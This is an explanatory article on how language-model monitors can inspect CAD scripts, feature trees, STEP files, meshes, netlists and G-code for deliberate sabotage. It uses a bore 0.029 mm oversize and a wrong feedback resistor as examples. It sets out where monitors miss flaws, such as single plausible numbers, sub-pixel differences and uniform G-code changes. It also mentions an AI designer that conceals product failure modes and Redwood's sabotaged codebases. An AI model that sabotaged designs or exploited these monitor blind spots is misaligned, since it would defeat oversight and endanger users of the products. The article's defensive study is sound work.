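# How language-model monitors can read CAD files, circuit schematics, netlists and G-code

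## Design files and what a monitor must recover from them

Computer-aided design (CAD) software is used to design physical objects, and electronic design automation software is used to design circuits. After several conversions, the files they produce drive the machines that cut, print, etch and solder. Until recently, engineers made nearly all of these files. Language models now make some of them, turning a sentence into a program that builds a bracket, or a list of requirements into a circuit. Another language model can act as a monitor, which reads the AI's work and flags anything that looks wrong or suspicious for review. The hardest thing for a monitor to catch is sabotage, a flaw that a person or an AI system put into the design on purpose.

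A monitor receives only a representation of the part or board, such as a rendered image, a script, a list of connections or a long file of machine instructions. A language model often receives a serialization, which is the design written out as a sequence of text. Each stage between the idea and the finished object uses its own form, and each conversion adds some information and discards some, so what a monitor can catch depends partly on which stage it reads from.

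### From a script to a machine part

For example, a flat plate measuring 120 × 80 × 10 mm has a single 20 mm hole, or bore, to hold a bearing. The bore must measure between 20.000 and 20.021 mm, a range that is called 20 H7 in the ISO system of fits. In a flawed version of the plate, the bore measures 20.05 mm, which is 0.029 mm over the upper limit. A bearing would sit loosely in it, though the two plates look identical to the eye.

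The designer may write a parametric script, a program in a language such as OpenSCAD or CadQuery that builds a shape from named dimensions. Or the designer may work with a mouse while the CAD program records a feature tree, an ordered list of the operations that build the part, such as drawing a rectangle, thickening it by 10 mm and cutting a hole. Either file may contain useful hints, such as a variable named "bearing_bore", but the permitted range for a dimension is often in a separate drawing or requirements document, because a single value is enough to cut the hole.

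To turn the recipe into a solid, the program calls a geometry kernel, the software library that computes and measures shapes (CadQuery uses one called OpenCASCADE). The result is a boundary representation, or B-rep, which *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a solid's faces, edges and vertices and a record of which ones adjoin. The plate has six flat faces and one cylindrical face. The recipe only implied these surfaces, but after the conversion software can query the cylinder's radius or the solid's volume directly. The conversion also drops the variable names, formulas, comments and usually the order of the steps, so the geometry alone doesn't show that the cylinder is a bearing seat.

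Engineers usually exchange B-rep solids in STEP, a vendor-neutral text format (ISO 10303). Some versions of STEP can carry tolerances as annotations on the geometry. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*, warn that a successful exchange does not prove that the annotations are complete or point to the right features.

For 3D printing, the CAD program next exports a mesh, usually as an STL file, which approximates the surface with flat triangles. *SAMS* (Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues, 2026) describes an STL file as a list of triangles, each with three corner points and a normal, an arrow that marks which side faces outward. The mesh preserves the plate's flat faces well. The bore becomes a ring of narrow flat strips, and the file no longer contains its diameter as a number, so a reader has to work it out from the corner points. Some companies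 want that loss because a mesh lets them sell a shape without handing over the design behind it. The export can also introduce defects, such as flipped triangles or surfaces that cut through each other, though slicing software repairs the simple ones.

A slicer then cuts the mesh into layers and writes G-code, the line-by-line instructions that drive the printer. Slicing discards the surface and adds many details that the shape didn't contain: the nozzle width, the pattern that fills the interior, the order of the moves, and the length of plastic to push out along each one. The part's orientation on the print bed also changes the text. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Beckwith, Naicker and colleagues (2021) sliced one bracket in 4,320 orientations and got 4,320 different files. They also stress that both conversions, from CAD to mesh and from mesh to G-code, lose design information and give an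 intruder a chance to alter the part unnoticed.

Manufacturing software usually plans the cuts for a milled part from the exact solid model rather than a mesh, and it specifies the tool, its speed and its feed rate. A plate with a bearing seat would normally be milled this way, so the final diameter of the bore depends on the tool and the machine as well as on the file.

### From a schematic to a circuit board

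The electrical example is a voltage regulator, a chip that holds a supply at a steady voltage. It compares the voltage on its feedback pin with an internal reference, Vref, and adjusts its output until the two match. Two resistors set the ratio. R1 runs from the output to the feedback pin and R2 from the pin to ground, so the pin receives Vout × R2/(R1 + R2). Setting that equal to Vref and rearranging gives

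Vout = Vref(1 + R1/R2)

With Vref at 0.8 V, R1 at 31.6 kΩ and R2 at 10 kΩ, the output is 0.8 × (1 + 31.6/10) = 3.328 V, close enough for a standard 3.3 V supply. If R1 has the wrong value, every chip on that supply receives the wrong voltage even though all the connections are correct. Each extra kilohm in R1 raises the output by 0.08 V.

*Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce, 2025) describes the usual steps in producing a circuit board. Engineers begin with a specification and a bill of materials, the list of parts to buy. They then draw a schematic, which shows the components and their connections, and often simulate it. Engineers draw schematics for other people to read, so they group related parts together and add notes to explain unusual choices.

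The software extracts a netlist from the schematic. This is a text list of the components and the nets, which are the electrical connections between their pins. The netlist assigns every connected pin to a named net, so nobody has to follow a line across a crowded page. It omits the arrangement of the drawing and usually the notes. The layout then gives each component a position and each net a copper path with a width, a layer and a distance from its neighbours. Those properties govern heat and interference, and a plain list of connections doesn't record them. The fabricator finally receives little more than the outlines of the copper and the positions of the holes. By then the value of R1 appears only in the parts list that goes to the assembler.

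Two automatic checks look for errors along this route. A design rule check looks for violations of design rules, such as copper tracks that run too close together. A layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the copper makes the connections shown in the schematic. Both would pass the faulty regulator, because the wrong value was already in the schematic and every later file copies it. Likewise, a script that gives the plate a bore of 20.05 mm produces a solid, a mesh and a toolpath that all agree. Comparing two files of the same design can show that they match, but not that either is correct.

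### Three reasons for a miss

A monitor may fail to flag a file of the bad plate or the bad regulator because the file does not contain the flaw. For example, a netlist does not show whether a copper track is too thin for its current, so the monitor has to check the layout. A flaw can also be introduced after the monitor reads a file. Beckwith and colleagues point out that tampering can happen at any stage before manufacture, including inside the slicer or while a file is in transit, so checking the mesh cannot reveal later changes to the G-code. In these cases a stronger model does not help, and the monitor needs another file or a measurement of the finished object.

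In other cases the file contains the flaw, but the model fails to extract it. A STEP file of the bad plate holds the bore's radius, 10.025 mm, as one number among many coordinates. On a drawing, the difficulty is visual. Chen and Cheng list text orientation, fonts, symbols and dense graphics as persistent obstacles, and add that an engineering reader must get the number, unit, sign and decimal point exactly right and attach them to the correct feature.

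A language model can extract very different amounts from the same circuit files depending on its prompt. *SPICED* (Chaudhuri, Thapar and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thirty netlists in the format of SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulators. Each netlist contained a hardware Trojan, a malicious addition to the circuit, and the model also received simulation logs and the circuit's specification. With a set of rules about how Trojans disturb voltages and currents, it identified 21% of the malicious components on average. With worked examples instead of the rules it identified 36%, and with both, 93%. The netlists, logs and specifications were the same throughout, so the low scores came from how the model read them. The model is old, and the netlists are variants of only three circuits with one type of Trojan, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

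A monitor can read a design file correctly and still miss an error because it has nothing to compare the values with. A diameter of 20.05 mm is fine for many holes. To flag this one, the monitor needs either the upper limit of 20.021 mm or the label H7 and the ISO table that gives its limits. To flag R1, it needs Vref from the regulator's datasheet and the intended 3.3 V from the specification, and the schematic may supply neither. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) observes that the missing reference for G-code is often the original model or a known-correct file.

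Sometimes a design satisfies one reference and violates another. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a real product with an exposed debugging port, which was harmless under the functional specification but violated a security requirement because an attacker could use it to take over the device. A monitor that had only the functional specification would have had no grounds to reject the design.

Chen and Cheng designed their proposed audit system around this gap. It stores versioned standards and requirements separately from the drawing's contents, compares numbers using fixed rules outside the language model, and sends the case to an engineer when a needed document is missing. They tried it on values that people had transcribed by hand and did not run the whole system, so the design is supported by argument but not yet by measurement. The argument still seems sound, because a language model is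 more useful for finding that 20.021 is the relevant number than for comparing 20.05 with it.

A detection rate alone does not separate these causes. If a test withholds the tolerance and the monitor approves the wide bore, the result reflects the missing document and is very little evidence of how well the model reads CAD.

### Sabotage and ordinary error

A file does not record intent. Roscoe and colleagues note that a geometric defect in a mesh can come from tampering or from a designer's mistake, and the 20.05 mm bore could just as well be a typo. A monitor should flag the bore either way, so the cause hardly matters for the verdict on a single file, but it does affect what the monitor should expect to find.

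Mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as mixed-up units, misplaced decimal points and forgotten features. Checkers reflect these patterns, either through rules that engineers write after past failures or through training examples. Sabotage need not follow them, because the saboteur chooses where to put it, and the rest of the design can be free of errors.

Before language-model monitors existed, Beckwith and colleagues ran a blind test of whether altered design files could be detected without the original model. One team altered 60 of 4,320 bracket files, using six methods that weaken the printed part. A separate team's best statistical method found 50 of them and raised no false alarms. The other ten all came from a single method, a uniform change across the whole file, and none of the team's techniques caught any of them. The techniques searched for outliers, and the researchers think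 a uniform change probably produced no sudden jump to detect. Earlier work had rated this kind of change the most obvious of all in checks on the finished part, so inspection after printing would probably have exposed it. The test was limited because every file came from the same bracket and only a small minority were altered.

Flaws have more possible sources when the designer is an AI system. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors from misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what people intended, and from targeted manipulation by outsiders. They add that the system might conceal ways a product can fail. They also expect people to check less carefully as errors become rarer, so any given flaw is less likely to be caught. This is a reason to monitor the output of good design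 models too, and to judge monitors on more than the mistakes weak models make.

### What researchers have tested

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that tested a language-model monitor on deliberate flaws in mechanical CAD files or circuit-board files. For boards, this is consistent with the survey by Srinivasan and colleagues, which covers 80 papers collected up to August 2025 and calls the use of generative AI for security validation "extremely underexplored". The two security papers that the survey places at the finished-device stage both show language models helping an attacker.

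The closest evidence in mechanical CAD comes from Mallis and colleagues, who borrowed a technique from software testing. They had a language model produce "mutants", versions of a correct part that each break a stated requirement. They also asked language models to write software tests from the requirement alone, and used a geometry library to run the tests on the solids. With brief descriptions, Claude Opus 4.6's tests caught the most mutants, 65%, while GPT-5.2's caught 49%. The researchers then let Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its tests over four rounds with feedback on what they had missed. On mutants not used in the revision, the catch rate rose from 55% to 73% for brief descriptions and from 64% to 79% for detailed ones.

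None of these models is still current. The experiment also differs from monitoring because the models wrote checks instead of reading the suspect file, and because the mutants came from a model that was told to break a requirement but was not told to avoid notice. Still, every mutant violated a requirement that the test writer had, so a missing reference cannot explain the misses. The revised tests missed at least a fifth of the new mutants.

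Research on deliberate flaws is much further along for computer chips, whose designers write them in a kind of program code. *TrojanWhisper* (2024) gave such code to general-purpose models and asked them to find hardware Trojans. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made no mistakes in the basic detection test. They were worse at locating the Trojans within the code, identifying 82–98% of the lines that trigger a Trojan but only 32–46% of the lines that do the harm. *TrojanLoC* (2025) trains classifiers on a language model's internal encoding of the code, both to detect Trojans in whole modules and to locate them line by line. Its dataset of more than 17,000 designs covers four families of Trojan, and success on those would be little evidence that the method works on other families.

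These figures don't apply to the plate or the regulator. A chip Trojan of this kind adds circuitry for a trigger and a payload, and a careful reader can notice that it serves no purpose. The wide bore and the wrong resistor each change only one number, and the new value is plausible. For software, auditors have been tested directly against sabotage. In *research sabotage in ml codebases*, the AI safety group Redwood Research prepared sabotaged variants of nine machine-learning research codebases and found that neither leading language models nor people working with a model's help caught the sabotage reliably.

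Most of the remaining evidence concerns comprehension or ordinary faults. In comprehension tests, a model answers questions about a part or a board, such as how many holes it has or which pins a net joins. Failure is informative, because a monitor that cannot recover a bore's diameter from a file has no basis for objecting to it. Success is weaker evidence, because the question directs the model to the right feature, and a monitor at work gets no such pointer. Tests on ordinary faults are closer to a monitor's task. *LLM-ADAM* (2026), for instance, uses language models to screen G-code for anomalies before printing starts. *CAD-bench* examines parts that AI agents design, in 17 tasks that range from basic solids to threaded pairs and working gear trains. It documents parts that compile, render and resemble the requested object but fail its mechanical requirements, and it finds these failures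 by measuring the exported geometry with checks specific to each task.

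## A machine part as rendered images, script and feature tree

Before anyone exports the plate, a monitor can receive it as rendered images, as the script that builds it, or as a feature tree. The format greatly affects what a language model can recover. In *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions twice, once with rendered images of a part and once with its code. The best score was 0.587 out of 1 with the images and 0.838 with the code.

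### The same questions about images and code

BenchCAD, a separate project from CAD-bench, contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts in 106 families, such as bevel gears, compression springs and flanges. Experts wrote a generator for each family and took the dimensions for 52 of them from published standards. The team ran every program, threw out those that crashed or built a degenerate solid, and had an expert look at pictures of the rest. The parts are therefore tidier than files from a working company. The researchers acknowledge that the parts lack handwritten manufacturing tolerances and undocumented design intent.

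Software generated the questions from templates and calculated the answers from each part's parameters. Typical questions are how many teeth a gear has or how its root diameter compares with its tip diameter. The answer is a ratio for about 60% of the 2,400 questions, a count for 35% and an ordering for the rest. A second author checked that four views of the part were enough to answer each question, so none concerns a feature hidden from outside.

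Zhang and colleagues sort the questions into four levels of capability:

- Recognition questions test whether a model can identify a part and combine several views into one volume.
- Operation questions test whether it can tell which CAD steps produced the features, such as extruding a profile or revolving it around an axis.
- Parameter questions concern the proportions and rules that an engineer would use, such as a gear's module, which ties the size of the teeth to the diameter of the wheel.
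- Spatial questions require the model to combine all of this across several coordinate frames.

The table gives the scores of three leading models of May 2026, run without extended reasoning, and of a control run with black images or no code. Each cell lists the image score first and the code score second.

| Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3 | No input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
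| Recognition | 0.750 / 0.914 | 0.699 / 0.868 | 0.636 / 0.879 | 0.376 / 0.040 |
| Operations | 0.462 / 0.782 | 0.464 / 0.800 | 0.423 / 0.805 | 0.325 / 0.257 |
| Parameters | 0.536 / 0.867 | 0.426 / 0.793 | 0.488 / 0.815 | 0.418 / 0.290 |
| Spatial | 0.688 / 0.537 | 0.668 / 0.595 | 0.548 / 0.731 | 0.296 / 0.420 |
| Total | 0.587 / 0.836 | 0.526 / 0.801 | 0.513 / 0.823 | 0.375 / 0.223 |

The representation mattered more than the model. Thirteen model configurations answered the code questions, and Gemini with extended reasoning scored highest, at 0.838. Even the weakest, an old Moonshot model, scored 0.620, which was higher than any score from images.

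A model can score 0.375 in the control without seeing any images, presumably because parts in one family have similar proportions and many counts are easy to guess. Gemini's 0.587 from images closes about a third of the gap between that control and a perfect score, while its best code result closes about four fifths of the gap between the code control and a perfect score. On the parameter questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than 0.01 above the control, so the images barely helped it. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.327 overall, below the no-image control.

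The spatial questions are an exception. Gemini and Claude answered them better from images than from code, while GPT-5.3 did better with code. Code gives a position as a chain of offsets from one working plane to the next, whereas a picture shows directly that two holes are on opposite sides. This is some reason to give a monitor both images and code.

Two details may have distorted the scores. Anthropic later ran another BenchCAD task and found that the task's prompt swapped all four camera positions. The image questions appear to use the same description, so the mistake may have affected them too, but it probably explains little of the gap because counts and ratios mostly don't depend on which view is which. The scoring rule is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe a tolerance of 5% on ratios and none on counts, but their instructions for reproducing the code results use a "mean symmetric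 ratio accuracy", which would give partial credit for near misses.

### Rebuilding a part from pictures

In the task that Anthropic reran, a model sees four images of a part and writes CadQuery code to rebuild it. The failed attempts in the original study show which details models miss. GPT-5.3 rebuilt a hex-head bolt without its thread or the chamfer (a small bevel) on its head. A bearing cap was extruded in the wrong direction, and a twisted bracket became two brackets at right angles with no twist between them. A coil spring made to the German standard DIN 2095 should have flattened end turns, but the rebuilt spring had an even pitch from end to end.

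Across a larger sample, GPT-5.3's programs contained 60% of the hole operations in the originals, 9% of the chamfers and none of the 25 fillets, which are rounded edges. These figures overstate how many features were lost, because a program can produce some of these shapes with other commands. Small edge features matter to a monitor because stress can concentrate in a corner without a fillet until the part cracks. The script or a measurement of the solid's edges reveals a missing fillet more reliably than a picture.

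Newer models rebuild parts much better, especially when they can use tools. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two solids share divided by the volume they occupy together. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.274 in the original study. On 1,000 of the parts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.437 from the images alone and 0.843 when it could also crop them, run code and check its own renders. AnotherWrapper's *Benchcad With Python Tool* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published results, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in October with 96.3%, probably on the same task.

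A high IoU is weak evidence that a monitor would catch a small flaw. The plate's volume is 96,000 mm³ without its bore and 92,858 mm³ with it, so a copy with no bore has an IoU of 92,858/96,000, or 0.967. The 20.05 mm bore removes only 16 mm³ more than the 20 mm one, which gives an IoU of 0.9998. Zhang and colleagues also calculate the score on a grid of 64 cells in each direction. On a 120 mm plate each cell is almost 2 mm wide, so the 0.05 mm difference would change the score very little, if at all.

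### Half a pixel

Suppose a renderer draws the whole plate in an image 1,000 pixels wide. The plate is 120 mm long, so one pixel covers 0.12 mm. The flawed bore is 0.05 mm, or 0.42 of a pixel, wider than the nominal 20 mm, so each of its two opposite edges moves by about a fifth of a pixel. The bore exceeds the permitted maximum of 20.021 mm by about a quarter of a pixel.

Renderers usually smooth edges, so the difference slightly changes the shade of the boundary pixels. Specialised software might measure this change, but a general vision model is unlikely to. In an image 2,400 pixels wide, the difference would be one pixel, provided the model doesn't shrink the image before processing it. More pixels did not consistently help in BenchCAD. When Zhang and colleagues raised the image size from 256 to 512 and then 768 pixels, GPT-5.3's IoU rose from 0.117 to 0.150, then fell to 0.142. With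 extended reasoning, it rose from 0.166 to 0.180, then fell to 0.117.

In a close-up that covers only 25 mm around the bore, a pixel shrinks to 0.025 mm and the two diameters differ by two pixels, which software that fits a circle to the edge could measure. But rendering the close-up requires the solid model, and a query to the geometry kernel returns the diameter, 20.05 mm, directly. Close-ups are more useful for features that are hard to describe in a query, such as a damaged thread or a step where two surfaces should meet smoothly.

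The calculation also assumed that the monitor knows the plate's length. An image alone doesn't show absolute size, because a plate twice as large looks the same from twice as far away. BenchCAD's renderer resizes every part so that its longest side equals 1, so the benchmark's questions ask for ratios and counts. If someone enters dimensions in inches and the software treats them as millimetres, the part comes out 25.4 times too small but looks correct in every view. A scale bar, one labelled dimension or the overall size in text would expose the mistake.

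Resizing a part does not change its ratios, but BenchCAD's questions do not test ratios precisely enough to check a bearing seat. The bore is 2.000 times the plate's thickness in the correct plate and 2.005 times in the flawed one. BenchCAD accepts answers within 5%, so any answer from about 1.9 to 2.1 counts as correct for either plate.

Models also make visual mistakes on things that are large enough to see. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The puzzles require a viewer to scan a whole image or follow something through it, and counting the holes in a perforated plate is a similar task. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions that people find easy.

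*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause and attributed 53% to visual perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferences about things outside the picture. The largest single cause, at 21%, was missing a visual cue that would have decided the question. A monitor that missed such a cue in a render would approve the part with no sign of the error.

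Tools make up for some of this. In Anthropic's testing on Chartography, a test of reading values from specialised charts, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop and process the image with code. A monitor that has to work from pictures should have at least those tools.

### Section cuts and dimensioned drawings

If the plate had a sealed void between its two large faces, every exterior render would match that of a sound plate. A section cut, a picture of the part sliced along a plane, shows the void only if the plane passes through it, so a monitor needs several cuts. Checking the volume first takes less work. A void of 10 × 10 × 5 mm would reduce the plate's volume by 500 mm³, or about 0.5%, which software can easily detect if it can calculate the expected volume from the requirements.

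Section cuts also show depth. From above, a hole that stops halfway through a thick block can look much like one that stops a millimetre short of the far side. A cut along the hole's axis shows the difference. Section cuts can also show how much material remains between two internal channels.

Dimensioned drawings avoid the pixel problem by printing the measurement beside the feature. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) gave AI agents engineering drawings of 40 parts, without written descriptions, and had them rebuild each part in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. One drawing shows outside, sectional and angled views of a 56 mm linkage arm and labels two small holes as 3 mm and 2 mm in diameter. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 84.66% of the available credit on the drawings and 61.03% across all 100 tasks, most of which start from written descriptions.

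These scores are for an agent with CAD software, and they include partial credit. The shape score also allows larger errors than a bearing seat does. It gives full marks for volume within 0.1% of the reference, and the flawed plate's volume differs from the correct one's by only 0.017%. The curved wall of the bore has 0.25% too much area, which is within the 1% allowed. Only the separate check of specified dimensions, which makes up the rest of the score, could catch the wide bore.

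A drawing supplied with the design may be out of date or may never have matched the solid model, so the monitor's own software should generate the sections and dimensions from the file that goes to the manufacturer.

### The plate as a script

In CadQuery, the flawed plate takes only a few lines:

```python
import cadquery as cq

length, width, thickness = 120.0, 80.0, 10.0
bearing_bore = 20.05    # 20 H7

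plate = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .hole(bearing_bore)
)
```

The `box` command makes the block, `faces(">Z")` selects its top face, and `hole` drills through it. A correct version might differ only in having 20.01 where this one has 20.05. The flaw, which occupied half a pixel in the rendered image, appears in the script as a plain-text number next to a comment that gives the class of fit.

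OpenSCAD describes the same plate as a `cube` with a `cylinder` subtracted from it, and it approximates circles with polygons. With its default settings, a hole with a diameter of 20.05 mm in the script becomes a 30-sided polygon that measures 20.05 mm between opposite corners but only 19.94 mm between opposite flats, so the bearing would not go in, even though the diameter in the script is too large. A designer can reduce the error by raising the number of sides.

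BenchCAD's editing task suggests that models handle single numbers in code well. A model receives a program and a written instruction, such as "increase the cylinder's radius from 4.5 to 5.85", and returns the changed program. The score measures how much of the gap between the original and target parts is closed by the edit. Across 748 edits, GPT-5.3 with extended reasoning scored 0.865, the highest of the ten configurations. Replacing one stated number was among the easiest edits, while rebuilding several features together remained difficult.

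Zhang and colleagues then took 100 of these edits and replaced the written instruction with a picture of the finished part. The model still had the original code, and had to work out from the picture what should change. The average scores of the four OpenAI models in this test fell to between 0.04 and 0.34. Scores fell almost to zero on dimension changes and to zero on complex rebuilds, but the models could still sometimes tell that a feature had appeared or disappeared. The researchers describe this as a collapse to near zero, which fits the scores on dimension changes better than the averages.

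This is discouraging for any plan to check scripts against approved renders, because the monitor would also have to find where a script and a picture differ. A missing hole might stand out, but a bore that is too wide would not. Adding a picture doesn't always help either. When the models received a picture of the original part along with the written instruction, three of the four stayed within two points of their earlier averages. o3 gained about seven points, while GPT-5.3 with extended reasoning lost 20 points on the complex rebuilds. The case for giving a monitor both the script and a picture is therefore stronger for spatial questions than for dimensions, and it depends on the model.

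### Where reading a script goes wrong

In a longer script, the number 20.05 may not appear at all. The program might take the bearing's outer diameter from one line and a clearance from a shared settings file, add them, and pass the sum to `hole`. To recover the hole's diameter, a model has to trace the whole calculation, including any later line that changes one of the values. Each step is easy, but more steps make a mistake more likely.

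The order of the commands also matters. In one BenchCAD case, the instruction was to cut a hole of 20 mm radius through the flange of a motor end cap, which has a raised boss on top. The reference solution cuts through both the flange and the boss. Three of the four leading models in this case, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1, put the cut before the line that adds the boss, so CadQuery built the boss as a solid disc across the opening. The instruction mentioned only the flange, so the mistake is partly excusable. But a reader who saw the `hole` command in these scripts could easily think the hole ran all the way through the finished part. A section cut, or a test for material along the axis, shows that the boss blocks it.

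Variable names and comments have no effect on the shape. The comment `# 20 H7` is evidence of the size range the designer wanted, which the monitor can look up in a table, but it is not evidence that the hole complies, and in this script the hole does not. A monitor should treat this comment, a variable named `min_wall` or a comment that gives a load rating as a requirement to check. It may also help to have the model read a second copy of the script with the comments removed and neutral variable names, so that it can't rely on a label instead of doing the calculation.

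Running the script and measuring the result deals with the chained values, the order of commands and the labels together. For the plate, one line is enough:

```python
[2 * edge.radius() for edge in plate.edges("%CIRCLE").vals()]
```

This returns 20.05 twice, once for each end of the bore. Ordinary code can then compare the result with the limit of 20.021. CadQuery scripts can run any Python code, so the monitor should run them in isolation, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs. A separate check is needed to confirm that the file someone later exports matches the script.

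### Changing a dimension to see what it controls

A part can have the right measurements at its default size and still contain a bad dependency. This matters because companies reuse parametric parts, and a bracket approved at one size may go into production at another. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested for such dependencies in 300 parts, 159 from BenchCAD and 141 from a public collection of modelling histories made in Autodesk's Fusion 360. For each part, a model writes the program in one task and edits existing CAD in another, for a total of 600 tasks.

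For the parameter test, the researchers pick one named dimension and a set of values for it, including the default and the limits of its range. They rebuild the part at every value and measure it. If θ is the value and C(θ) is the resulting solid, the part passes only if

b(θ) ∧ g(C(θ), θ) ∧ r(C(θ))

holds for every θ in the set and every protected property r. Here b means that the part rebuilds as a valid solid, g that the intended feature has the size θ calls for, and r that a property which should stay fixed has done so. For the plate, one could set `bearing_bore` to 18, 20 and 22 mm. The measured hole should follow exactly, and the outside should stay at 120 × 80 × 10 mm.

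Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the eight models, with 41.4% of its parts passing. Qwen3.5-35B did worst, at 6.3%. Many of the failures were programs that did not produce a valid solid. Claude's programs produced a valid solid in 58.0% of cases, which suggests that roughly three in ten of its working parts failed when the dimension changed. The test catches names that have no effect, control the wrong feature, or also change something else.

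In one generated part, the parameter for the flange radius also moved the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. The part built without errors at every setting, but at the smallest radius a simulation under load showed a stress of 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part. Across all the simulations, moving away from the default size changed the verdict in only 22 of 435 comparisons with the reference part, so most of the structural problems were already present at the default size.

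The pass rates are weak evidence of how well current models design parts, because the models tested are about a year old and had one attempt per task. The method is more useful to a monitor than the scores. It needs no judgement from a language model once someone has listed which dimension should drive which feature and what should stay fixed. However, Singh and colleagues varied only one parameter per part and left coupled parameters for later work.

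### Reading a feature tree

A feature tree contains much of the same information as a script and is usually short. In the 100 reference parts of Chen and colleagues, the median number of solid features is six and the maximum is 20. These trees are often stored in proprietary formats, so the monitor depends on the CAD program to export them as text. FreeCAD can do this through its Python interface. Onshape, a browser-based CAD program, defines its features in the FeatureScript language, in which lengths include their units.

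Dependencies between features are harder for models to follow than the feature list. Singh and colleagues grouped the edits to the Fusion 360 parts by the structure of their history. When the history only added an independent body, 247 of 248 edits succeeded. When it joined bodies, cut into them or created several, between 40% and 46% succeeded. The edits were simple changes to an extrusion distance or a radius, so the difficulty apparently came from what else depended on those values. These results are for editing, not monitoring, but a monitor has to follow the same dependencies to determine what a changed sketch affects.

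Designers can suppress a feature in the tree, which keeps it listed but leaves it out of the solid. They often have good reasons, such as keeping a long and a short version of a part in one file. If the text version of the tree doesn't show which features are suppressed, it may list a reinforcing rib that the finished part lacks. The monitor needs to know whether each feature is suppressed in the version that will be manufactured, and it can check this for ribs by counting them on the rebuilt solid.

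Dimensions in a tree can also take their values from equations, spreadsheets or other parts. The tree might define the bore as the shaft's diameter plus a clearance, while the shaft is in a file the monitor never received. A saved solid can be out of date if a linked value has changed since the part was last rebuilt. The remedy is to load the part with all its linked files, force a rebuild and measure the result.

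A feature tree can also have almost no history. If a designer imports a finished solid, the tree lists it as a single entry without its dimensions. Chen and colleagues reject submissions that contain such fixed shapes. Imported parts are common in ordinary work, so a monitor could reasonably accept them but measure them more carefully.

Exporting the part as a plain solid removes the feature tree, and a checker can lose most of the named dimensions with it. A trussed plate from Chen and colleagues has 86 named dimensions, of which their software reads 78 from the sketches and features and measures 8 on the finished solid. For a joint connector, it reads 37 and measures 7. Much of the information in the tree is still present in the solid's faces and edges, but software would have to work out which of them each name referred to. A monitor should therefore ask for the native CAD file along with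 the export. It can use the tree to find out what to measure, then measure the exported solid, because that is the file the manufacturer receives.

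## The finished shape in STEP files and meshes

Manufacturers usually receive the plate as a STEP file. The format is plain text, so a monitor can read it without CAD software. A short header gives the author and the version of the standard, and a data section defines the part one entity at a time. An entity can be a point, a direction, an edge, a face or a whole solid. Each entity has a number that other entities use to refer to it.

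### From the solid to the bore

In the flawed plate, these lines lead from the solid to the bore. The entity numbers are illustrative, and a real file has many other lines between these.

```
#15  = MANIFOLD_SOLID_BREP('',#16);
#16  = CLOSED_SHELL('',(#17,#57,#97,#137,#164,#190,#216));
#216 = ADVANCED_FACE('',(#217),#231,.F.);
#231 = CYLINDRICAL_SURFACE('',#232,10.025);
#232 = AXIS2_PLACEMENT_3D('',#233,#234,#235);
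#233 = CARTESIAN_POINT('',(0.,0.,5.));
#234 = DIRECTION('',(0.,0.,1.));
```

Entity #15 is the solid. It refers to a closed shell, #16, which is the complete skin of the part. The shell lists seven faces, of which six are flat and one is the wall of the bore. The bore's face, #216, refers to its boundary (#217) and to the surface it lies on (#231), a cylinder with a radius of 10.025 mm. Entity #232 gives the position and direction of the cylinder's axis.

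The `.F.` at the end of the face's line stands for "false". The cylinder's normal, which always points away from the axis, points into the part's material here instead of out of it. The material is therefore outside the cylinder, and the face is the wall of a hole. If the value were `.T.`, the face would be the outer surface of a solid pin with the same radius.

The flawed file gives the bore's radius as 10.025, where the file of the correct plate, with its 20 mm bore, gives 10. Unlike a picture, the file gives the size exactly, but a reader needs other facts to see that it is wrong. The reader has to double the radius to get the diameter, 20.05 mm, which is over the limit of 20.021 mm. The unit of length is in a separate entity, perhaps hundreds of lines away, and the limit and any mention of a bearing are usually in another document. The circular edges at the two ends of the bore repeat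 the radius on their own lines, and a geometry kernel can check that the copies agree. That check misses this error because the script passed the same wrong value to all of them.

A sealed internal cavity is easier to find. No outside view shows it, but STEP has a special entity for a solid that contains one:

```
#15  = BREP_WITH_VOIDS('',#16,(#300));
#300 = ORIENTED_CLOSED_SHELL('',*,#301,.F.);
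#301 = CLOSED_SHELL('',(#302,#342,#382,#422,#449,#476));
```

The outer shell is still #16, and #301 is a second, six-faced shell around a box-shaped void. An ordinary text search can find the entity's name without a language model. The monitor then has to decide whether the void belongs there, since some parts, such as floats, are hollow on purpose. A cavity with an opening to the outside is part of the outer shell and doesn't appear under this name, so the monitor needs a section cut or a volume check to find it.

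### Putting related lines together

A part with a few hundred faces has thousands of entities, and the line for a face can be far from the lines for its surface and edges. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *STEP-LLM* when they trained language models to write STEP files from short captions, so they reordered the training files. Their software treats the solid as the root of a tree and follows each branch to its end before starting the next (depth-first order). It then renumbers the entities in sequence. The extract for the bore above is already in this order: solid, shell, face, surface, axis.

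The software also adds short notes to the text, such as how many entities a branch contains and how deep it goes. These notes help the model keep track of the overall structure when one branch ends and another begins.

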